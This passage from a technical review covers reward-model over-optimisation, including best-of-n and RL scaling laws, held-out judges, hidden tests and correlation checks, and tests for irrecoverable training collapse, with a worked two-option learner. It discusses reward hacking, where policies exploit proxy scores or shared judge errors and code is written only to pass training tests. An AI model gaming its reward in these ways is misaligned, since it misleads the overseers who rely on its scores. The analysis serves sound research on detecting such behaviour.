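| Distance at which the gain is gone | twice the peak distance | about 2.7 times the peak distance |

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for convenience, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or KL = 4, which takes about 147 answers per prompt. The gain falls to zero at d = 4, but reaching that distance takes about 24 million answers per prompt, so best-of-n is hard to over-optimise badly by accident. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

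Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the peak came later and was higher. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

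KL is a limited measure of optimisation because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for comparable results. A safe KL distance for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe distance for the other. The gold model is itself a proxy for people, so the experiment cannot detect where its labels differ from what people want.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. There are M comparisons in the preference data, a KL budget of K, and a share p of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that

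average gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second term arises because the data cover a limited number of answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and provide no information about any others. The best of N independent normal draws is typically about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so the useful KL budget grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

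The effect of exceeding that budget depends on the proxy. In their proof, the proxy assigns each answer its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Average proxy reward and average gold reward are then equal under any policy that uses only those comparisons, so a larger budget can leave the gold reward flat but cannot lower it. Limited data alone therefore gives a plateau, while a decline requires a proxy that is worse than the data would allow, as trained networks usually are.

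Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then recorded the highest gold gain from best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a constant plus a multiple of √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √log M fit better than log M.

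So the slow growth is well supported, but its exact form is less so. If the gain were strictly proportional to √log M, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. The experiment selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already produced. It used no human preferences and trained no policy against the proxies.

### Other shapes, and a wrong score that does no harm

The goal need not rise and then fall. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied best-of-n and similar selection methods and describe four possible shapes. They depend on how true reward changes with the proxy among the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring answers:

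| Among the lowest scores | Among the highest scores | True reward as optimisation increases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| rises with the proxy | rises with the proxy | improves throughout |
| rises | falls | improves, then declines |
| falls | rises | declines, then improves |
| falls | falls | declines from the start |

True reward can change direction more than once as optimisation against a proxy increases, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it can turn at most once, whatever its relation to the proxy. Let u be an answer's rank under the proxy, from 0 to 1, and let its true reward be u − 0.4u¹⁰ + 0.1u¹⁰⁰. This rises at both ends of the range, so the theorem predicts steady improvement. Under best-of-n, the average of uᵏ is n/(n + k), so the average true reward rises from 0.465 at n = 1 to 0.719 at n = 9, falls to 0.676 at n = 90, and then climbs back towards 0.7. The theorem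 does hold if true reward turns at most once as the rank rises. In general, though, a run whose true reward has started to fall may still change direction, and so may one that is still improving.

An inaccurate score need not lead to over-optimisation. Wahi's example is a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant c. Every output's score is wrong, possibly by a lot, but the outputs are still ranked correctly, so selecting on the proxy cannot systematically lower the true reward. In group-relative training the constant cancels out, because each output's advantage is calculated by subtracting the group's average score from its own.

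Conversely, a proxy can be right about nearly all answers and still lead optimisation to bad ones. In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. In one version, this affected only the top 5% of answers. With 50 answers to choose from, the chance that at least one falls in that 5% is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%, and best-of-n then picks one of them. A proxy's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it works under optimisation, which favours high-scoring answers rather than sampling at random.

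### When nobody can measure the goal directly

All these curves depend on a gold score that someone can compute, and there may be none for a model that gives legal advice or writes research plans. Researchers must then infer over-optimisation from the score being optimised and another imperfect measure. Wahi recommends stating what an independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as ground truth.

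A common second measure is a *held-out judge*, a model that grades outputs but is not used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a run on medical questions in which the training score and a separate gold score first rose together. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600, when the training score had reached 72%. In a run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Both runs would have looked like steady progress from the training score alone.

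A held-out judge helps only with errors it does not share with the training score. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) collects evidence that language-model judges favour their own outputs and those of models trained on data from related models, and that reward models with common pretraining make correlated errors. The review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that combining several judges reduces over-optimisation but does not remove it. Better instructions may not help much either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of calibrating a judge in which four successive changes to its rubric's content produced no progress.

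If the score rises while a held-out judge's marks fall, at least one of them has stopped tracking the goal, and somebody should read the outputs. If both rise, the evidence is less conclusive, because the model may have improved or may be exploiting an error that the score and the judge share.

Human experts are less likely to share a model's blind spots, but their time is scarce and serious failures can be rare. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example of 20 defects among 1,000 items. A proportional sample of 100 contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Experts can check more of the suspicious items if they reweight the results afterwards. Jarmak also points out that two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time, so high agreement between graders can't replace expert checks.

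For software, *hidden tests* can expose a program written to satisfy only the tests that the model trained on, but they miss failures that neither set covers. Wang and colleagues note more broadly that checkers of code and mathematics are narrow proxies, because they reward a checkable final result regardless of how the model reached it. A test may also have failed to run properly or have run on the wrong version of the code, which Jarmak separates from the question of whether the test is any good. Hidden tests also become less independent each time the developers use them to choose a checkpoint or repair a reward.

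Another option is to track the correlation between the proxy and an independent score during training. Sahoo and Shenk did this over a moving window. The correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.020, so the legal-style score did not help predict whether an answer was right. But this check can raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. If a model has mastered its task and every answer gets full marks, the scores don't vary, so there is no correlation to find even though the model is fine. If every answer gains the same useless padding, the correlation can stay positive while average quality drops, because the better answers can still outscore the worse ones.

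The independent score can also fail to show the damage. Sahoo and Shenk scored right answers +1, wrong answers −1 and missing answers 0. Before training, 50% of answers were right and 40% were wrong, so the average score was 0.10. After training, 7.2% were right and 3.7% were wrong, so the average was about 0.035. Accuracy collapsed but the score changed little, because it is close to zero both when right and wrong answers nearly cancel out and when the model rarely answers.

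They also computed a "regret gap", the rise in the proxy minus a scaled rise in the true score. They set the scale from the first tenth of training, when they assume the two move together. Their checkpoints show accuracy already falling in that period, so the gap's size means little here. A third diagnostic measured how lawyerly the text looked and depended mostly on length. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum, as the answers got worse. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic should not share features with the proxy it monitors.

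Part of the measured collapse may be an artefact of the 256-token response limit. After training, the model's responses filled that limit, and because the model had to put its answer last, many answers may have been cut off. A rerun with a higher limit would show how many. The experiment also used a single random seed.

### When stopping early or going back is enough

Stopping early works if performance on the goal improved before it declined and someone can tell roughly where the peak was. Returning to a checkpoint also requires one saved near the peak. In the medical run, going back to step 240 would have recovered about three points. In the legal run, the best version on record is the untrained model. Best-of-n needs no checkpoint, since reducing n restores the earlier behaviour at once. Khalaf and colleagues give a method for finding the best n, but it requires a sample of answers with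 known true rewards.

Picking the checkpoint with the highest score can also mislead, because that score is partly luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the developers test each one on a fresh sample of 320 questions. The standard error of each score is about 2.8 percentage points, so the highest score will on average be about five points too high. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new questions removes this bias.

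Penalising movement away from the initial policy has much the same effect as stopping early. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty made the policy stop sooner without improving the gold score at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. The rule from Aouad and colleagues helps to plan a stopping point as the data grow, but it does not give its numerical value, because p is unknown in practice.

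The score has to change too, or the same training from the same checkpoint will tend to find its defect again. If researchers cover a distance d in k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning gives

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

so the refreshed scores add βd log k. Gao and colleagues derive this on the assumption that α and β stay the same and that distances add up across stages, and they expect it to fail for very short stages.

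The new reward models need new evidence about the goal. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model during training by feeding it the policy's internal representations, but they add no new evidence about the goal. This raised win rates on a chat benchmark by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. However, the updates label the reward model's highest-scoring answers as better and its lowest-scoring answers as worse, so an error in that ranking can become its next training label. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* instead adds occasional gold checks to the reward and reports that frequent checks curb the exploitation. A developer who does this needs a separate set of checks for evaluation, because the model now trains on the first set.

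If no good checkpoint survives, the only options are to start again or to train the over-optimised model on a better score. Further training can be slow when the model has almost stopped producing the behaviour the new score would reward.

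## Irrecoverable collapse defined by failed interventions

An over-optimised model may be slow to retrain, and a model with no learning signal may need easier questions, but both can improve with the right intervention. Calling a model irrecoverably collapsed means claiming that no available intervention will work. The evidence people usually cite, that the model behaves narrowly, performs badly and has stopped changing, doesn't establish this claim, even taken together.

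### Narrow, bad and unchanging

Narrow behaviour can widen again without intervention. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) trained looped language models, which pass each token through the same block of layers several times. An exit gate assigns a probability to stopping after each pass. In three of four runs that started at the full learning rate, the gate put 99–100% of its probability on stopping after the first pass, so the later passes received almost no training. Two of these runs recovered unaided by about step 1,000. The third was still stuck at step 2,267, when the researchers stopped it, so nobody knows whether it would have recovered.

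Poor performance is no better as evidence of irrecoverable collapse. Every untrained network performs badly, and the grokking networks did badly on unseen data until they generalised. In the looped models, the loss at step 2,000 didn't distinguish the stuck run (2.38) from the two recovered runs (2.36 and 2.39).

A model may also fail to change because the intervention was too weak. Marchenko and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on their models at a learning rate of 0.000001, and none of four runs moved the policy appreciably in up to 421 steps. At ten times that rate, another run raised accuracy on GSM8K from 35.3% to 47.3% in 140 steps. The runs differed in their tasks and starting checkpoints, so the learning rate may not explain all of the difference, but it would have been a mistake to conclude from the first four runs that the models could not change.

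A healthy model can show all three signs at once. The small transformer that Gopalani and Hu studied showed them all during its plateau and then learned the task.

### Which interventions, what budget, what counts as recovery

A failed attempt at recovery is evidence only about the intervention that was tried. Zhang (2026) shows how much this matters in *Silent Collapse*, where he trained a small language model on simple stories over several generations, each learning increasingly from text written by the previous one. He then trained the saved models from four generations of one run on a mixture of generated and real text, using three different budgets for each model. The table gives the resulting perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

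| Generation | 0.5% real text, 400 steps | 2% real text, 800 steps | 10% real text, 1,600 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

If recovery means a perplexity below 60, one of the four models recovers on the smallest budget, three on the middle one and all four on the largest. If it means a perplexity below 40, one model fails to recover even on the largest budget, and oddly that is generation 2, the least degraded of the four. No model in the table recovered to the level of the runs in which Zhang limited the share of generated text from the start, which ended with perplexities between about 11 and 14.

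Zhang calls a collapse irreversible if perplexity rises above five times its lowest value and never comes back down during the run. This definition covers only what happens when the same training continues, so it doesn't rule out recovery with real text, which brought generation 8's perplexity down to 38.8. He also concludes that recoverability weakens before the damage becomes visible. The table supports this only in part, because generation 4 recovered better than generation 2 on every budget. Recovery on the smallest budget clearly worsens from generation 6, which is also when the damage typically became visible across his five runs.

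A claim about recoverability has to specify the interventions, the budget and the standard for success. If there are several interventions, recoverability should be the highest probability of success among them rather than the average. Suppose one of ten interventions always works and the other nine never do. An intervention chosen at random succeeds 10% of the time, but anyone who knows which one works can recover the system every time.

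Ecologists have used definitions of this kind for lakes that turn murky with algae. Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, defines a lake's resilience in terms of the cost of restoring it. *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* defines the probability of resilience as the highest probability, over all management strategies, of reaching a robust state within a time limit. A state is robust if a lake in that state is likely to keep the desired property for a long time. The robustness condition also suits learning systems, because a model that reaches the standard at one checkpoint and loses it at the next has not recovered in any useful sense.

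### Four grades of being stuck

People use "irreversible" for at least four situations, which need different evidence and have different remedies.

**The learner cannot leave the state by itself.** The update rule keeps it there, or brings it back after small disturbances. A unit that outputs zero on every training example is stuck in this way. New data that activates the unit, or a reset of its weights, can free it. Such a state therefore shows only that more of the same training won't help.

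Khanh and Hoa (2025), in *Entropy Collapse: A Universal Failure Mode of Intelligent Systems*, use "irreversible" for a case like this. They model a system that chooses among N options and learns from its own choices. Each update replaces the probability p of an option with

(1 − β) × pᵅ / (sum of pᵅ over all options) + β/N

Here α is the strength of the feedback and β is the share of fresh, evenly spread data. With 50 options and β = 0.003, an even spread becomes unstable once α exceeds about 1.003. At that point, a collapsed state in which one option has 82% of the probability is also stable. Khanh and Hoa conclude that late interventions fail and only prevention is reliable.

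However, in their model, lowering α after the collapse can still reverse it, given enough updates. If α drops to 1, each update removes 0.3% of the gap between the dominant option's probability and an even share, so that probability falls from 82% to 10% in about 770 updates. If α drops to 0.9, the same fall takes 11 updates. For a language model that trains on its own samples, α is 1 divided by the sampling temperature, so lowering α means sampling at a higher temperature.

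**The learner makes progress too slowly.** A proof that a learner will eventually succeed may have no practical use. Researchers had already proved that softmax policy gradient, a basic reinforcement-learning method, eventually approaches the best policy. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs problems on which this takes impractically long, even with exact gradients, a starting policy that favours no action and at most three actions per situation.

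The problem is a chain of situations in which learning the right action in one depends on having learned it in earlier ones. Ignoring constants, the time to learn each main situation is at least the time for the situation two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. If one takes a million steps, the situation two places later takes at least a billion, and the one two places after that at least about 30 trillion. A different update rule, natural policy gradient, avoids this growth. The number of steps in its known guarantee doesn't depend on the number of situations and grows only polynomially with how far ahead the learner has to plan.

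The UN's climate panel calls a state irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery from it takes much longer than reaching it did, according to The World's *The climate word of the day is 'irreversible'* (2014). The stuck exit gate could qualify, since it collapsed within a few hundred steps and stayed collapsed for most of 2,267. But this definition covers only natural recovery. The two runs that recovered had a stronger penalty on uneven exit probabilities, and nobody tried strengthening that penalty in the stuck run.

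**No intervention tried has worked.** Repeated experiments can support this grade, but only until somebody finds one that does. Marchenko and colleagues had another failure that looked irrecoverable for a while. With certain placements of the normalisation layers, which control the size of internal signals, the loss flattened near 7.4, while other versions reached about 2. Neither lengthening the warm-up from 1,000 to 10,000 steps nor quadrupling the batch size helped. Cutting the number of passes from four to three or fewer brought the loss below 3, and moving the normalisation layers solved the problem.

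However, each of those attempts was a new run, so they show how to avoid the failure but not whether a network that has already failed could be repaired. Preventing a collapse and reversing it are easy to confuse because they often involve the same settings.

**The lost information exists nowhere else.** Once the one-parameter learner has settled at 1, its starting value can't be computed from its state and can only be recovered from an earlier record. Similarly, a language model that has forgotten rare facts after training on its own text can relearn them from the original documents, but only if those documents survive.

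Such records can be hard to get. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that it is often infeasible to keep finding fresh human data or to separate it reliably from generated text. This grade is the closest to absolute irreversibility, but it still depends on a search, because somebody may have a copy or be able to collect the facts again.

### Does a saved checkpoint make every collapse reversible?

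One could object that no neural network ever collapses irrecoverably, because nearly every serious training run saves checkpoints and its trainers can resume from an earlier one.

Restoring an earlier checkpoint is usually the right choice for the people running the project, but it doesn't show that the collapsed state was recoverable, because it replaces that state with another. The result would be the same if the discarded weights had been healthy, collapsed or random. If restoration counted as an intervention, every state with a good backup would have a recoverability of 1, and the measure could no longer distinguish a model that needs a little real text from one that can no longer learn.

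Restoring a checkpoint also discards whatever the model learned after it was saved and wastes the computation used for that training. The old training set-up will probably cause the same collapse again, and a healthy checkpoint may not exist, as in the legal-style run of Sahoo and Shenk.

Some cases fall in between, such as resetting one layer or averaging the collapsed weights with older ones. These keep part of the present state, so whether they work depends on what that state still contains. They can reasonably be counted as interventions if they are listed as such and the same treatment is also tested on random weights. If random weights do just as well, the collapsed state contributed nothing to the recovery.

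### Cody's rule

Cody's January 2026 preprint turns failed interventions into a formal test. Before the test begins, the observer fixes a set of permitted interventions and an observation window of W steps. At every time step, the observer sorts the system's outputs into clusters, which Cody calls states, and records the entropy H of the clusters and the share D of outputs in the largest one.

An intervention counts as a success if the entropy changes by more than a threshold δ in at least one step of the window:

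|H at this step − H at the previous step| > δ

The observer repeats the interventions N times from the same state, where N is typically 10 to 100, and divides the number of successes by N to get the estimated recovery probability P. The system has collapsed if all three of these conditions hold:

- H is at or below a minimum, so the outputs lack diversity.
- D is at or above a maximum, so one type of output dominates.
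- P is at or below a tolerance ε, which Cody says is typically between 0.01 and 0.10.

The declaration stands until an intervention succeeds and P rises above the tolerance again. Cody adds an early warning based on "structural stress", which is how much the latest change in entropy exceeds the previous one. The warning level is the lowest stress above which interventions have succeeded at a rate no higher than the tolerance.

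Cody illustrates this with a language model that repeatedly trains on its own output, with 1,000 responses per step sorted into 50 clusters. Entropy falls from about 3.9 at the start to 3.1 at step 15 and 2.0 at step 25, while the largest cluster's share grows from 8% to 55%. The intervention at step 25 adds 200 prompts chosen to draw out varied responses, followed by one round of training on the enlarged set. Three of 20 trials succeed within the next ten steps. Cody declares collapse because this gives P = 0.15, below the tolerance of 0.20.

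The paper presents this as an empirical demonstration, but the study generated no original datasets, so the numbers are best read as a worked example, which can still show whether a rule works as intended.

### Does the rule detect collapse?

The main problem is that the rule counts a further fall in entropy as a success, because it uses the size of the change and ignores its direction. In the example, entropy fell by 1.1 over the ten steps before the intervention, or about 0.11 per step, and the threshold δ is 0.05. If the collapse had continued at the same pace, all 20 trials would have counted as successes. Only three did, so in the other 17 the fall must have slowed sharply at about the time the trials began. Cody doesn't say whether entropy rose or fell in the three successes.

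He says he chose δ to exceed the background fluctuations before the intervention. But even in the early phase, when the decline was gentle, entropy fell by 0.8 in 15 steps, about 0.053 per step. The window also starts at the intervention step, so it can include a change that happened before the intervention had any effect.

The same definition misses real recoveries. If entropy rose by 0.04 in each of ten steps, the total gain of 0.4 would still count as a failure. Entropy would also stay the same if a model's most common output moved from one cluster to another and the shares were the same as before, even though the model would behave very differently.

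Cody calls his definition of recovery intentionally weak because it requires only evidence that an intervention can still change the system's course. A weak definition would be sensible if it measured the intervention's effect, because repeated failure to produce even a slight change would be strong evidence of irrecoverable collapse. Measuring that effect requires a control group of copies that continue without the intervention, like the continued training that Wu and colleagues included in their comparison. The test should also require entropy to rise above the control group's level and stay there.

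A second problem is that the rule doesn't measure performance. The model that always names the right capital of France, however the question is worded, meets all three conditions while doing what people want. Cody expects well-converged systems to recover diversity under intervention, but a learner at a good fixed point returns to it after a small disturbance, so mild interventions should fail to restore diversity there too. A better test would be to change the goal, for example by rewarding answers in French, and check whether the model can learn the new behaviour.

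The entropy condition can also exclude real collapses. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* describes policies whose entropy rose again after they collapsed but whose task performance did not. Low entropy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for collapse, and the rule would be better if it required poor performance on the goal instead.

Cody acknowledges that a system can look unrecoverable under mild interventions and recover under stronger ones. He considers this "not a defect", because operators can only use the corrective actions they have, and they can withdraw the declaration when a new one works. This is a good reason to define recoverability relative to a stated set of interventions. With that definition, the example's 20 trials provide evidence only about the one mild intervention they all repeat, not about others, such as the 10% of real text that helped Zhang's models.

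His reply about short windows is similar. A short window leads to earlier declarations of collapse and a long one allows for slow recovery, so the observer should match the window to the system's pace and fix it in advance. Fixing the window stops people from adjusting it until they get the answer they want, but it doesn't ensure that the window is long enough. The looped models that took about 1,000 steps to recover would have failed a 500-step test.

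### What three successes in 20 can establish

Even with a perfect definition of success, 20 trials would leave a lot of uncertainty. The usual error bar for a proportion is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from −0.6% to 30.6%, even though a probability can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such error bars are usually too narrow for small samples, and that they have zero width when every trial fails.

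The exact (Clopper-Pearson) method gives a 95% interval of 3.2% to 37.9%. Bowyer and colleagues consider it too cautious and prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends for yes-or-no data. The Wilson interval is 5.2% to 36.0%. By any of these methods, the true recovery probability could easily be above the 20% tolerance. If we initially assume that every recovery probability is equally likely, three successes in 20 give a 63% chance that the true value is below 20%.

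The rule compares only the estimate with the tolerance, so it will often declare collapse when the true recovery probability is above the tolerance. With 20 trials and a tolerance of 0.20, up to four successes satisfy the recovery condition. A system with a true recovery probability of 30% would produce four or fewer about 24% of the time. The choice of tolerance also matters. At 0.10, the top of Cody's typical range, an estimate of 0.15 would not have met the condition at step 25. But Cody reports that varying the tolerance between 0.10 and 0.30 moved the declaration by only a few steps.

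The trials may also not measure recoverability as the rule defines it. The rule requires repeating interventions from the same state, whereas the example repeats the protocol "from the same pretrained initialization". If each trial reran the training from the beginning, the 20 models could have been in 20 different states by step 25. The result would then describe how often this kind of training leads to a recoverable model, which is useful but doesn't show how recoverable any one of the 20 models is.

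### What a sound declaration costs

The observer can do better by asking for an upper limit on the recovery probability. Suppose that every trial fails. If the true recovery probability is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To put p below the tolerance with 95% confidence, we need enough trials to make that chance at most 5% when p equals the tolerance:

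n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − tolerance)

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the same formula for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. They warn against concluding from this that the treatment is harmless. Quality Digest, a trade publication, gives the formula as a common rule for deciding how many factory parts to inspect.

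| Tolerance | Trials needed if all fail | Trials needed if one succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 14 | 22 |
| 0.10 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |

With 20 trials, only zero successes would have put the recovery probability below 0.20 with 95% confidence. At a tolerance of 0.01, the strict end of Cody's range, even 100 failures in 100 trials are not enough, because the upper limit is still about 3%.

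These numbers apply to each intervention separately. If an observer divides 59 trials among six interventions, each gets about ten, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Showing that all six have a recovery probability below 5% takes 59 trials of each, or 354. At Zhang's largest budget, one trial uses as much training as a whole generation, so 59 trials would use more than six times as much as the run that produced generation 8.

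The trials also have to be independent. Testing one failed run at ten later checkpoints adds almost no evidence, since the checkpoints all come from the same run. Running 59 copies with different random seeds is better, but they can still share a cause of failure. The *AutoRL* agents found a fault in how their grader matched answer options, and a fault like that could spoil every trial. Cody also has governments and scientific communities in mind, but nobody can restore their starting state and run the trial again, so this kind of evidence is mostly unavailable for them.

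The tolerance for a single attempt has to depend on how many attempts the trainers can make, because one success is enough to save a model. They can keep the copy that recovered and delete the others. If each attempt has a 15% chance of working, as in Cody's example, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts works is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96%. A system that meets his recovery condition could therefore be almost certain to recover if its trainers can make 20 attempts. If a team has made 59 attempts and all have failed, the same number of attempts would have had a 95% chance of rescuing a model whose chance per attempt was only 5%.

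## How the three conditions overlap in a two-option learner

A learner with two options and one parameter can be solved exactly, but its score can still be flat because it has converged, is over-optimised, or needs millions of steps to leave a poor choice.

Let the options be A and B. The learner picks B with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

and otherwise picks A. The parameter θ is the logarithm of the odds on B, so θ = 0 means even odds. If A scores a and B scores b, the average score is (1 − p)a + pb. This changes with p at the rate b − a, and p changes with θ at the rate p(1 − p). A gradient step that raises the average score therefore changes θ by

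ηp(1 − p)(b − a)

The learning rate η is 1 unless stated otherwise. The factor p(1 − p) is 1/4 when the learner is equally likely to pick either option and close to zero when it nearly always picks the same one.

### Three learners in the same state

Suppose three learners each pick B only once in a million choices, so θ is −13.8. They differ only in their options' scores and true values.

| Learner | A: score | A: true value | B: score | B: true value |
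| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settled | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Misled | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Stranded | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The average score is 0.7999998 for the settled and misled learners and 0.8000002 for the stranded one, so all three would show a steady 0.8 on any plot. They also have the same parameter and the same entropy of about 0.000015. No measurement of their present behaviour could tell them apart without information about option B, which they almost never try.

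The settled learner has converged on the better option. The misled learner has converged too, but it is over-optimised. If it started at even odds, its score rose from 0.70 to 0.80 while the true value of its choices fell from 0.45 to 0.30. The stranded learner has not converged, because each step moves it very slightly towards B.

### Five million steps to even odds

To find how long the stranded learner takes, treat the steps as continuous time and write Δ for B's score minus A's. Since p(1 − p) = 1/(2 + e^θ + e^(−θ)), the time needed for a small change dθ is

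dt = (2 + e^θ + e^(−θ)) dθ / (ηΔ)

Adding this up from θ = −D to θ = 0 gives the time to reach even odds:

T = (2D + e^D − e^(−D)) / (ηΔ) = (2D + 2 sinh D) / (ηΔ)

With D = 13.8 and Δ = 0.2, T is about 5 million steps. Nearly all of it comes from e^D, the odds against B, which fall by only about 0.2 per step. After 4.5 million steps, B's probability is only one in 100,000. It passes 1% about 540 steps before the end, so the score stays below 0.802 until then.

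The earlier one-parameter learner needed only about 120 steps from an equally small start, because its displacement grew by 10% per step. Here B's probability at first grows by 0.00002% per step, because its growth rate is proportional to that probability.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues, in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, prove a similar result for any number of options. For any learning rate up to 1, there are starting policies from which softmax policy gradient needs at least C/(Δp) steps to escape a poor option, where p is the starting probability of the best option and C is a positive constant. In the two-option model, the wait is roughly 1/(Δp). In the paper's experiments, escape time also grows in proportion to 1/p when p is small.

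### What other interventions do to the stranded learner

The five million steps assume that the trainers simply continue. Other interventions are much faster:

| Intervention | Steps until B has a probability of 99% |
| --- | --- |
| Continue training | about 5 million |
| Continue with a tenfold learning rate | about 500,000 |
| Reset θ to 0, then train as before | about 540 |
| Use the exact natural gradient | about 90 |
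| Train on examples in which B is the right answer | about 115 |

If the budget is 10,000 steps, the learner's recoverability is 0 under the top two interventions and 1 under the other three.

Resetting θ hardly counts as recovery, though, because θ is this learner's entire state, so a reset is the same as restoring a checkpoint. The natural gradient and the examples both start from the existing state, so they are better evidence that the state is recoverable.

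The examples work because they remove the factor p, the probability of the right answer, from the update. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) compares the two kinds of learning in a similar model. The update has a factor p(1 − p) when the system learns from its own attempts, but only 1 − p when it learns from the right answer. If p starts at one in a million, learning from the right answer raises θ by almost 1 per step, and the two options are equally likely after about 15 steps. But someone has to know that B is the right answer, and in many real cases nobody does.

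The natural gradient cancels the factor p(1 − p), so θ rises by 0.2 per step however small p is, much as steady evidence shifts a Bayesian's log-odds. This assumes the trainers can compute the exact gradient. A learner that estimates it from its own choices must first try B, which takes a million attempts on average.

### How over-optimisation becomes irrecoverable

The misled learner can get into the same difficulty through ordinary training. Suppose it starts at even odds and trains on the wrong score for t steps. The formula for T also applies in this direction, so 2D + 2 sinh D = 0.2t. For large t, the odds against B are about 0.2t, so B's probability is about 1/(0.2t).

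Now the trainers correct the score. B is truly better by 0.3, and the learner has to cover the same distance D in the other direction. This takes 0.2t/0.3 steps, or two thirds of t.

| Steps on the wrong score | Probability of B | Score | True value | Steps back to even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 6.4% | 0.787 | 0.319 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 0.52% | 0.799 | 0.302 | 667 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.800 | 0.300 | about 67,000 |
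| 10,000,000 | 0.00005% | 0.800 | 0.300 | about 6.7 million |

Most of the drop in true value occurs in the first few hundred steps. After that, the score and the true value barely change, but the recovery time keeps growing. Between step 1,000 and step 10 million, the score rises by about 0.001 while the recovery time grows ten-thousandfold.

The learner has no sharp point of no return, because the limit depends on how many steps it is given to recover. If it has 10,000 steps to return to even odds, it becomes irrecoverable after 15,000 steps of training on the wrong score, and doubling the recovery budget doubles this limit. A misled learner that has trained for five million steps is converged, over-optimised and, with the 10,000-step budget, irrecoverably collapsed. Its collapse would not be irreversible under the UN climate panel's definition, because recovery takes less time than the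 damage did. That depends on the gaps between the two options on the wrong score and the true score. If B were truly better by only 0.01, recovery would take 20 times as long as the damage.

The same arithmetic is a reason to stop training a settled learner early. After t steps its score is about 1/t below 0.8, so training beyond step 1,000 can add only about 0.001. Every further step also makes the learner slower to adapt if the options' values change. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that the shortfall cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t, even with exact gradients.

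They also analyse an entropy bonus, which rewards the learner for keeping its choices varied. In the two-option model, a bonus of weight 0.1 changes the update to

ηp(1 − p)(Δ − 0.1θ)

If the misled learner has this bonus from the start, θ stops at −2 and B keeps a probability of 12%. Once the trainers correct the score, the learner reaches even odds in fewer than 40 steps. But a settled learner with the same bonus also picks the worse option 12% of the time. Adding the bonus late helps much less, because p(1 − p) multiplies the bonus too. The stranded learner would still need about 680,000 steps to reach even odds.

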